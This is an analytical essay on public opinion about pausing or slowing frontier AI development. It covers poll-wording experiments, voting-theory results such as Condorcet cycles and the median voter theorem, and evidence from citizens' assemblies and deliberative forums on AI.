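YouGov's second April 2023 poll, of 1,000 adult US citizens, was the clearest randomised test on a pause. YouGov asked all respondents whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but gave them different text to read first.

| What people read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
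| The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, the fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 333 people, and chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap between two of them. The four-point rise is therefore no evidence that mentioning the letter's fears increased support, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. We can be more confident that a majority supported the pause under all three wordings.

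The critics' reply that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened research with great social and economic benefits hardly reduced support. This doesn't contradict Chong and Druckman, because the fears had added so little support that the reply had almost nothing to cancel. Anthis and colleagues also asked about the pause from the critics' point of view and found 66 per cent in support, three points fewer than with the supporters' arguments. They did not vary the wording systematically, so their comparison is weaker than YouGov's, but it also shows only a small difference. One or two sentences of argument probably moved support for a six-month pause by only a few points in 2023.

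In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were significantly more likely than a control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use, a far more drastic policy than a pause in frontier training. In one control group, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported such a ban. By autumn 2026, Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to stop or slow AI. The questions differ too much to show that the parties swapped places, but the results give some reason to doubt that either party's voters have a settled view.

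### Extinction, jobs and China

In the debate over the 2023 letter, many ethicists feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, showing 10,800 participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show whether funders and regulators get distracted. The ethicists had complained about funders and regulators too, so the experiments answer only part of their objection.

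A message can worry people without making them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Extinction scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

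The scores are relative. A person moved by all four messages still had to call one the least compelling, so a low score doesn't mean that extinction messages put people off. The study also didn't measure support for a pause or require anyone to sign or write anything. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason for caution about jobs. People cared about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

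Even so, the ranking fits the November 2026 votes on data centres, where concerns close to home also mattered most. Campaigners for a pause may recruit more people with a message about jobs, but many of those people might be satisfied with other policies.

Longer exposure to the extinction argument may change opinions more than a single sentence does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The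 share who called the risk a global priority had little room to grow, and went from 93 to 96 per cent. The participants had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. They also answered soon after hearing the argument, so the rise may have been temporary.

Naming a cause in a poll question about human extinction makes people more worried. In YouGov's second poll, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about extinction from nuclear weapons should also be worried about extinction in general. Concern about AI causing it was 46 per cent, also slightly higher than the general figure. A poll that asks only about AI may therefore overstate how much people worry about it.

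Opponents of a pause often argue that China will win, but the effect of this argument has been studied much less. There appears to be no published experiment in which only some respondents saw it before being asked about a pause. The AI Policy Institute included objections to many of the policies it asked about, but it showed them to everyone, so its results can't show how much the objections reduced support.

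A conjoint experiment would be a good way to learn which features of a proposed pause affect public support. People choose between pairs of proposals whose features are set at random, so researchers can separate the effect of each feature from the others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to study AI regulation in general, varying features such as whether the rules were national or international and whether their purpose was safety or innovation. An experiment on a pause could vary whether China has to comply, how long the pause lasts and who checks compliance. If support fell only when China was exempt, campaigners would know that people objected to a unilateral pause rather than to any pause.

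### From one question to a campaign

No published experiment appears to have asked one group about a pause with two possible answers and another group with several. All three versions of YouGov's question ended with the same choice between support and opposition. The claim that a yes-or-no question changes poll results on frontier training is therefore based on older experiments about other subjects and on comparisons between separate polls.

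A pollster could run the missing experiment cheaply by offering half of a sample the choices "pause" and "continue", and the other half those two plus "slow down". With 2,000 people, about as many as CBS interviewed, the test would usually detect a difference of six or seven points in support for a pause. The pollster could then ask everyone who chose "slow down" which of the other two they would pick, to measure how that group splits, which is now guesswork.

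The effects of the word "forbid", of people's tendency to agree, and of middle answers will probably appear in questions about AI too, because they come from how people read questions, not the subject. Their size is harder to predict. Many people have not thought much about frontier training, so small wording changes could matter more than they do for a familiar issue like crime. But there was little sign of this in YouGov's test, at least for a short pause that most people supported.

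The effects of arguments carry over less well from surveys to campaigns. In a survey, people read a message they might otherwise have ignored and answer a few seconds later. During a campaign, they hear many messages over months, often from politicians they already trust or dislike. Chong and Druckman came closer to campaign conditions in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), where participants met opposing arguments days or weeks apart. Most people ended up on the side of the argument they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. If that holds for AI, the result of a referendum on a pause could depend on which side could spend more in the final week.

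YouGov's experiment also took place in 2023, before American politicians had taken clear sides on a pause. A Republican who read the question after September 2026 might recall that Trump had refused a slowdown. The same three wordings might now produce larger differences, or none if people have already made up their minds.

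## What voting theory says about two options and more than two

Whoever writes a referendum ballot can sometimes change the result by adding or removing an option, even if nobody's opinion changes. Late advertising can also win a referendum, but it does so by changing people's minds.

### One electorate, three results

Suppose voters can continue frontier training at its present pace, slow it down or pause it. The table uses invented numbers.

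| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Continue, slow, pause | 38% |
| Pause, slow, continue | 34% |
| Slow, pause, continue | 18% |
| Slow, continue, pause | 10% |

If each person votes once, for their favourite, continuing wins with 38 per cent, ahead of a pause with 34 and a slowdown with 28. If the ballot offers only "pause" and "continue", the people who wanted a slowdown have to pick one. Most prefer the pause, which wins by 52 to 48.

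In two-way votes, a slowdown would beat continuing by 62 to 38 and a pause by 66 to 34. Voting theorists call an option that beats each of the others in this way the pairwise winner, or the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, mandatory standards were the Condorcet winner, beating both a ban and no regulation.

Letting people rank the options might not help the slowdown win. Under one common method of counting ranked ballots, officials eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer each of those votes to the voter's next choice. They would eliminate the slowdown first, and the pause would then beat continuing by 52 to 48.

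### Majorities that go in a circle

Nobody in that electorate ranks a slowdown last. Now suppose that about a third of voters do, again with invented numbers.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Continue, slow, pause | 35% |
| Slow, pause, continue | 33% |
| Pause, continue, slow | 32% |

Continuing beats a slowdown by 67 to 33, a slowdown beats a pause by 68 to 32, and a pause beats continuing by 65 to 35. The majorities form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever option wins, about two-thirds of voters would have preferred a particular alternative.

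People might rank a slowdown last, below both a pause and full speed, for different reasons. One person might believe that a slowdown delays new medicines and still ends in AI that nobody can control, so if companies won't stop, the public may as well have the benefits sooner. Another might fear "safety-washing" and expect official approval of a slower race to make a real halt harder to win. A third might want a pause that includes China but prefer full speed to a slowdown by America alone. Someone who only finds a slowdown inadequate needn't rank it last. Miotti says that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction, but a person who agrees with him could still think it does no harm.

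Legislatures often vote on two options at a time, and the winner faces the next option. When majority preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continue | Continue or pause | Pause |
| Slow or pause | Slow | Slow or continue | Continue |
| Pause or continue | Pause | Pause or slow | Slow |

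If people vote honestly, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants a pause only has to put the other two against each other first. Voters who expect this can respond strategically. Those who like a pause least could vote for a slowdown in the first vote, even though they prefer continuing, because a slowdown would then beat the pause. But if everyone thought ahead like this, each order would still produce a different winner, and the chair would just have to choose a different order. When one option beats each of the others head to head and people vote honestly, the order makes no difference.

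Cycles seem to be uncommon. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) reports that several studies have found few in practice. The high estimates come from calculations in which every possible ranking is equally likely, and in a large electorate even a slight departure from that can make a cycle very improbable. The invented cycle would also disappear if 18 of the 32 percentage points of voters who rank a slowdown last moved it up to second place. The slowdown would then beat continuing by 51 to 49 and still beat the pause by 68 to 32, without any voter changing their favourite.

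### Preferences that fit on one line

In the electorate where a slowdown beats both alternatives, the options lie on a line from continuing to slowing down to pausing, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Theorists call these preferences single-peaked because a graph of how much a voter likes each option has only one peak. The graph for someone who ranks a slowdown last has a peak at each end.

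The Scottish economist Duncan Black (1948) proved that if all voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are arranged in order of their favourites. In the invented electorate, 38 per cent favour "continue", 28 per cent "slow" and 34 per cent "pause", so the median voter wants a slowdown. A slowdown beats continuing with 62 per cent of the vote, because everyone who favours "slow" or "pause" votes for it. It beats a pause with 66 per cent, from those who favour "slow" or "continue".

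The result holds even in a deeply divided electorate. Suppose 49 per cent of voters most want to continue, 49 per cent most want a pause, and 2 per cent most want a slowdown. If both camps rank the slowdown second, it beats each of the other options by 51 to 49. A debate split into two hostile camps can therefore still have a compromise that would win a majority against either camp's first choice, but a vote that counts only first choices would not reveal it.

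Real proposals are harder to arrange on a line because they differ in who has to comply, what triggers a halt and who checks compliance, as well as in speed. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's conclusion does not extend to choices with more than one dimension. They prove a weaker result, that under certain conditions the average voter's favourite cannot lose if a challenger needs 64 per cent of the vote. A legislature could make a compromise more stable by requiring a large majority to overturn it. But if a 64 per cent rule applied today, a 60 per cent majority for slowing down would fail to change the present pace.

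### Whether discussion brings people onto the same line

People who discuss an issue may come to see it in similar terms even if they still disagree about what to do. For example, they might realise that cleaner sources of electricity tend to cost more, and then each rank the options by how much they would pay for clean air.

List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from nine deliberative polls. In each poll, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options before and after a weekend of discussion. The polls covered thirteen issues. Nine were about electricity in Texas, where utility companies had commissioned six of the polls. The other four issues were Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and property tax sharing around New Haven, Connecticut.

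The researchers looked for the line that fitted the largest share of people's rankings and used that share as the score. In the invented cycle, a line with "slow" in the middle fits 68 per cent of voters, one with "continue" in the middle fits 67 per cent, and one with "pause" in the middle fits 65 per cent, so the score is 68 per cent. That is close to the lowest possible score, because with three options and no ties, at least one line always fits two-thirds or more of voters. With four options, the minimum falls to a third.

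| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the share fitting one line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 points |
| High | 3 | −0.6 points |
| All issues | 13 | +10.1 points |

The share rose most on tax sharing in New Haven, from about 52 to 80 per cent. On average, people's first choices became slightly more spread out, so they were not just converging on the same favourite. Among the participants who knew the most facts at the end, the share rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points, compared with 5.2 among the rest. This suggests that learning contributed to the rise, though better-informed people may also differ in other ways.

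A randomised experiment by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, makes it more likely that the discussion itself caused the change. Half of the New Haven participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. List and colleagues report that each half made most or all of its gain on tax sharing while discussing it. If the briefing papers or the journey to the event had caused the gain, its timing would not have depended on which subject each half discussed first.

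All thirteen issues had a pairwise winner both before and after discussion, so the study doesn't show discussion removing a cycle. But the winner changed on eight of them. In Australia, participants began by favouring a directly elected president and ended by favouring one appointed by parliament. An assembly on frontier training might therefore make the public's preferences easier to combine and also reach a different answer from the polls.

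By autumn 2026, AI was getting far more attention than tax sharing in New Haven had, so the lack of an average gain on well-known issues may be the better guide. On those issues, the better-informed participants moved 8.1 points closer to a common line, while the others moved 10.6 points away from it. Three issues are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that an assembly on AI would need to make sure its members had learned what each proposal involved.

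### Who supplies the line

Participants' views may fit on one line after a weekend of discussion because the organisers framed the issue along that line. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, argues that organisers shape the result when they define the problem and choose the options, experts and briefing material. They can do this unintentionally, and even when they give both sides equal space. At a 2007 deliberative poll with 367 people from across the European Union, opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent. Good arguments or the way the event presented pensions might explain the fall, and Barisione says only a specially designed experiment could separate the two.

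Some of List and colleagues' results fit this objection. On tax sharing, where they found the largest gain, the organisers had worded the four options as steps from full local control to compulsory sharing, so participants hardly needed to discover an order themselves. However, the share also rose by about 9 to 16 points on eight of the nine other issues with low or moderate public attention, where the options had no such obvious order. The wording of the options can't explain those gains, though the briefing papers might have suggested an order.

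A briefing on frontier training could list proposals from fastest to slowest, which would put a slowdown in the middle. It could also arrange them by who decides, from companies to national governments to an international body. The compromise in the middle would then be national regulation, with no set speed. Organisers could measure the effect of the arrangement by giving each version to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups' final rankings.

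Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, doubt that people can easily come to share a line. To reach one through discussion, people would have to agree on which two values conflict, what the words for those values mean, and where each option falls between them. Krueger and Belrose could not agree on a line from "dangerous" to "safe", because he thinks a halt would make the world safer and she thinks it would make it less safe. Their rankings might still fit on a line from fast to slow, with the two of them at opposite ends. So voters can have single-peaked preferences, and majority voting can work, even if they understand the options quite differently.

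Ottonelli and Porello also worry that placing views on a shared line treats different views as opposing ones, because people in the middle then appear to hold only a mixture of the two extremes. Karpf objects that Anthropic's chief executive should not set the terms. That objection is about who has power, so it has no place on a line from "continue" to "pause", even if an organiser offers five speeds instead of two. Barisione proposes that organisers present competing accounts of what the issue is about and let participants redefine it as they go, which would help more than adding points to the line.

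### The case for two options

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle when there are only two options, and there is also a mathematical argument for putting just two to a vote. In 1952, the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. List explains that the method must work for any combination of votes, treat all voters equally, treat both options equally, and respond to votes in the right direction, so that extra support never hurts an option and one changed vote breaks a tie. Requiring two-thirds of voters to approve a pause would not treat both options equally, because continuing would win with just over a third of the vote.

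With two options, majority rule meets five fairly modest conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, including never producing a cycle and never letting one person always decide. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can meet all five when there are three or more options.

A choice between two options also leaves less room for manipulation, since nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. With three options, people can often gain by voting for something other than their favourite. If everyone in the first table votes for their favourite, continuing wins, though it is the last choice of the 34 per cent who most want a pause. They could have got their second choice by voting for a slowdown. The 18 per cent who rank a slowdown first and a pause second could instead elect the pause by voting for it. Together these two groups are a majority against continuing, but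 continuing wins if each waits for the other to switch.

Supporters of two-way votes can also argue that they give a clearer mandate. Unless there is a tie, the winner has more than half the votes. If a pause won a referendum by 52 to 48, the government would find it hard to claim that the public wanted training to continue. But the mandate might not last. In the invented electorate, 66 per cent would prefer a slowdown to the pause that had just won, so opponents would have good reason to demand another vote.

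List describes a further argument, Condorcet's jury theorem, for cases in which one of the two options is objectively correct. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, and larger groups are right more often. The theorem is less reassuring about frontier training, because voters who follow the same news don't judge independently, and nobody knows whether they would do better than chance at predicting what advanced AI will do. If most of them were more likely to be wrong than right, a larger vote would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

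May's theorem applies once someone has chosen the two options, and it requires equal treatment only for those two, not for options left off the ballot. A two-way vote therefore suits the end of a process better than the beginning. Voters could first choose between a slowdown and a pause, then decide whether they prefer the winner to continuing, much as New Zealand did when it considered a new flag. In the invented electorate, a slowdown would win.

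### Riker: splitting a majority with a new issue

In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the American political scientist William Riker used the word heresthetic for arranging a choice so that the losing side of an argument can win without persuading anyone that they were wrong. One method is to raise a second issue that divides the existing majority. In Riker's best-known example, Abraham Lincoln asked his rival Stephen Douglas in 1858 whether settlers could keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. If Douglas said yes, he would anger southern Democrats, and if he said no, he would lose voters in Illinois.

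The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was about safety and public support. In response, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, raised a second issue, China. It said a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). People who agree that superintelligence is dangerous may disagree about whether China is the greater danger.

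In the first invented electorate, a pause beats continuing by 52% to 48%. Suppose a third of the 18% who rank the options "slow, pause, continue" (6% of all voters) decide that falling behind China would be worse than carrying on, and swap their last two choices. Continuing then beats a pause by 54% to 46%, although nobody has become less afraid of AI. The slowdown still beats both alternatives, because these voters still rank it first, so the argument about China changes the winner only if the slowdown is not on the ballot.

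Riker's theory applies even if the new issue is raised sincerely. Competition with China is a reasonable concern, and the think tank may have raised it simply because it was worried. Campaigners can answer, like the supporter in Alexander's dialogue, that they want a halt that binds China too. This would win back people who feared falling behind, but probably not those who think China would cheat.

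### Schattschneider: choosing the alternatives

Black began his 1948 paper by taking the options as given: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions." But the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that people disagree about many things at once, so whoever decides which disagreement politics will be about also decides who ends up on the same side.

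In a preprint from May 2026, Roussel and colleagues model two rival countries that each have only two options, to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing gives maximum safety. The model could have let each country choose any level of safety, but they say they limited the options to two to reflect how governments actually decide.

An earlier model, which let countries choose any level of safety, produced two kinds of outcome, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both race. Roussel and colleagues get two more by limiting the choice to "pause" or "race" and by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival. In one, both countries would like to pause together, but each fears being the only one to do so. In the other, the leading country pauses and the one behind races to catch up.

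Two of the paper's seven authors list the Future of Life Institute among their affiliations. But simplifying a model is normal, and the paper tests whether a moratorium could ever serve a country's own interests, which needs only those two choices. The claim about how governments decide is harder to defend. The White House accord and the Frontier Act, for example, are neither simply a pause nor a race. A country afraid to pause alone might also be willing to slow down first. Slowing down could build enough trust for a joint pause or relieve the pressure to agree on one, and a model with only two choices can't show which.

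## What happens when people chosen by lot discuss AI

Organisers have asked people chosen by lot how chatbots should behave, which tasks AI agents should do, and what Switzerland should do about AI and jobs. A short search found no organisers who had asked such a group to decide on a pause, a slowdown or a superintelligence ban. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would do so. For now, the evidence comes from groups that discussed other questions about AI, or subjects such as immigration and taxes. It can still suggest whether members set conditions rather than choose a side, as poll respondents do, and whether discussion brings opponents closer together.

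### An assembly that chose its own issues

In November 2025 the University of Geneva and the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. Its members spent four full days over two weekends deciding which issues mattered and drafting proposals themselves, rather than choosing from a list of policies.

According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers looked for participants by writing to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. A questionnaire drew 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents were willing and free to attend. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of them, adjusting each volunteer's chances so that the group would roughly resemble the region's population.

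On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament then discussed data security, regulation and dependence on foreign technology. After more talks on the second day, members sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They narrowed these to five issues on the third day and wrote two objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals in groups and then debated them together, voting when they had to choose. The final wording appeared on a large screen so that members could check each edit.

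| Issue | One of the proposals |
|---|---|
| The role of the state | A federal office for AI and new technologies |
| Access and education | More money for sport, culture and other activities that bring people together |
| Work | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Telling human work from AI's | A label certifying that a person made something |
| Responsible practices | An independent body to audit whether AI users and providers behave ethically |

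None of the report's 20 proposals would slow the development of AI, although the members wrote in their preamble that AI is developing "very rapidly, perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They instead asked politicians, institutions and the public to act without delay. Many Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may want the same thing, since either faster lawmaking or slower AI development could narrow the gap between technology and law.

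The members did call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. That is closer to the worries behind a pause, but it concerns what systems may do after companies have trained them.

Of the people in the region who answered the questionnaire, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But the programme in the report had no session on slowing frontier training, and the members were writing mainly for Swiss institutions, which cannot halt a training run in California. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the members had considered a slowdown and rejected it. An assembly in a country with a leading AI company might have chosen different issues.

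Nobody had to answer the proposals. The organisers call them a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection, and the report names no authority that had promised a reply.

### Panels closer to government

Two earlier panels met closer to policymakers. In November 2023 Connected by Data, a British non-profit, convened the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members followed the public events around the British government's AI Safety Summit, then wrote recommendations, including one for a global body on AI that would include citizens. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, its government brought together 60 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends to discuss what they expected of European AI policy. Both remits were broad enough for members to raise the speed of development, which is a different task from comparing a pause with its alternatives.

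A European panel in autumn 2026 had a clearer route to officials. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions on "democratic resilience" and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would inform its work on the subject, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The panel wanted people to benefit from new technologies while the risks are properly managed, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. That position is broad enough for both Amodei and Zuckerberg to accept. AI was one of a dozen topics, alongside others such as social media, inequality and preparing for crises, so the panel had little time to develop a more specific position.

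### Forums for AI companies

The largest mini-publics on AI have been deliberative polls for technology companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, has held several with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, participants discussed what principles should guide how chatbots engage with users.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the forum over one weekend. Meta picked the countries, and YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels. The briefing set out arguments for and against 38 proposals, and an advisory committee vetted it. Participants talked by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet participants to speak. Each group then agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.

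Another 1,108 people, the control group, answered the surveys but did not join the discussions. Researchers subtract the control group's change of opinion from the participants' change, because news or advertising could have affected both groups. If participants lowered a rating by two points and the control group lowered it by half a point, only 1.5 points of the drop are attributed to the forum.

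By this measure the weekend changed fairly little. Participants moved significantly further than the control group on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. With 38 proposals and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about two such results per country, so the American total is not far above chance. The comparison is also imperfect. About 39 per cent of the people invited to the forum completed it, while 74 per cent of the control group answered the second survey, so the participants were probably keener to begin with. In Germany the two groups already differed on 13 proposals before the discussions began.

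Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that did not change also deserve attention, because participants still held them despite the counter-arguments. That is fair, though a survey can't distinguish someone who reconsidered and kept the same opinion from someone who never reconsidered.

Meta held another forum in October 2024, on how AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) should interact with users and how much they should personalise their actions. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal in an industry-wide forum with 503 people from India and the United States. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says outside academics and groups, including the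 Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, vetted the briefing. It also announced a second such forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions about agents.

None of these companies gave participants a decision to make. Meta was free to ignore the results, and its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company wanted feedback to "complement the input we receive from experts".

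### Whether to build AI, how fast, or how to use it

The remits differ more than the shared vocabulary of "public input" suggests.

| Mini-public | Members | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Principles for how chatbots treat users |
| Meta forum, 2024 | Nearly 900 | How AI agents should interact with users |
| Stanford poll on Colorado's AI law, 2025 | 254 | Rules for algorithms that help make decisions about people |
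| EPFL assembly, 2025 | 40 | Whatever members thought most important about AI |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | How people should use AI agents, and where agents are most valuable |
| European panel, 2026 | About 150 | How to strengthen democracy, with AI as one topic |

Discussion in the company forums started from the assumption that the product would exist. The 2025 forum's first guiding question was "How should AI agents be used?", according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). A participant who thought that companies should stop making agents more capable could ask for tighter safeguards, but the question presupposed that agents would exist.

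The Colorado poll came closer to regulation. Its participants, 202 from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, discussed a state law on the legal duties of companies that develop or use decision-making algorithms, for instance in hiring, healthcare and housing. But the law concerns predictive systems, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* contrasts with generative AI, the kind that frontier companies train. The lab's other technology deliberations, listed in *Understanding AI Adoption*, include AI in schools, internet governance and false information in Taiwan. Participants could discuss any of these subjects, including the Colorado law, without learning how frontier models are trained.

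Companies have an obvious reason to avoid asking whether they should slow down, but universities and governments have less reason to avoid the question. They may have thought it too technical or, outside the United States and China, beyond their power. There was also less demand for an answer before September 2026, because few company heads had said the pace itself was a problem.

Some supporters of assemblies would not give them certain technical tasks. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing an incident such as a system's unexpected behaviour, because this needs fast analysis by specialists and the details could be dangerous to share. Xiyue thinks assemblies can, however, develop norms about safety and responsibility. A decision about the pace of AI development involves both kinds of work. Members could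 say how much risk would justify giving up new medicines for two years, but they would have to rely on others to estimate the risk.

### Conditions where polls find sides

The clearest pattern in the company forums is that people accept uses of AI under conditions. At the 2025 forum, participants were wary of agents that handle complex medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if a person had to approve the final action. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), who helps run the Stanford lab, sees the same attitude in Meta's earlier forums, where people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed.

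The 2023 figures suggest that polls can detect this even without discussion. Participants gave the ratings below before the discussions, scoring each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Chatbots should use a person's past conversations to serve them better | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 5.08 | 4.14 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
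| If the user is informed | 7.88 | 7.35 | 7.17 | 6.87 |
| Difference | 2.80 | 3.21 | 2.13 | 1.76 |

Adding the condition raised support by about two to three points before any discussion. The forum's largest significant effect in any country was 1.15 points, in Brazil, where participants became more opposed to using conversations without telling people. The same people rated both versions, which made the contrast easier to notice, so separate samples might have shown a smaller gap. Even so, respondents to an ordinary survey can take conditions into account if the questions state them.

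A pollster could learn a good deal about public views on conditional pauses without convening an assembly. Quinnipiac did a little of this with a four-answer question that tied "stop" to an evaluation of safety.

EPFL's members wrote conditions for AI, including a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs, a measure between banning the technology and leaving it alone. They also wanted stable funding for AI research and an independent body to audit ethical practice. A poll asking only whether they were for or against AI would have missed all of this. But nobody polled them that way, so we can't tell how many would have picked a side.

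The conditions in these forums would also inconvenience companies only a little, by making them notify users or wait for their approval. A company that has to stop training until it passes a test might lose billions of dollars and its place in the market, and its customers might lose better products. People who insist on notice or approval will not necessarily accept a pause in training.

### How talking can push people further apart

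The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) gathered evidence in *The Law of Group Polarization* that discussion tends to move groups towards a more extreme version of what their members already thought. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage will probably oppose it more strongly after discussing it with each other.

Sunstein's *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* describes an experiment in Colorado that grouped liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives. Before they talked, the liberals favoured an international treaty on global warming and the conservatives were slightly against it. Afterwards, the liberals favoured it more strongly and the conservatives strongly opposed it. The same thing happened with affirmative action.

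One explanation is that like-minded people mostly give one another arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose that each of eight supporters of a pause knows three arguments for it and one against, and that no two people know the same argument. Once everyone has spoken, each of them has heard 24 arguments for a pause and eight against, so the difference has grown from two to 16. If the group instead had four supporters and four opponents, and each opponent knew three arguments against a pause and one for it, everyone would hear 16 arguments on each side.

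The other, social explanation is that people like to be well thought of. Someone who only mildly favours a pause may feel half-hearted in a room of people who passionately want one, and can fix that by favouring it more strongly.

Much of the debate on frontier training happens in like-minded groups, like those in Colorado. Campaigners talk to other campaigners, and AI laboratory employees spend the day with colleagues who chose the same job. If Sunstein is right, some of the disagreement between them comes from who they talk to. A citizens' assembly would have the same problem if everyone who accepted the invitation leaned the same way.

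### America in One Room

In 2019 a much larger experiment produced the opposite result. NORC at the University of Chicago recruited 523 registered voters from 47 states for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Over a long weekend they discussed immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without attending.

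Before the event, participants rated 49 policy proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of them. Stanford News (2021), citing a conference paper by the organisers, reports that the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26 afterwards, significantly so on 19. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the researchers' retrospective on the event, reports significant movement on all 26. The two counts may use different measures, but even the lower one covers nearly three-quarters of the most divisive proposals.

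The published study, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), also found a large fall in affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people in the other party rather than disagreement with their policies. The control group makes it unlikely that these changes came from that month's news or from the tendency of extreme answers to look milder when researchers ask a second time.

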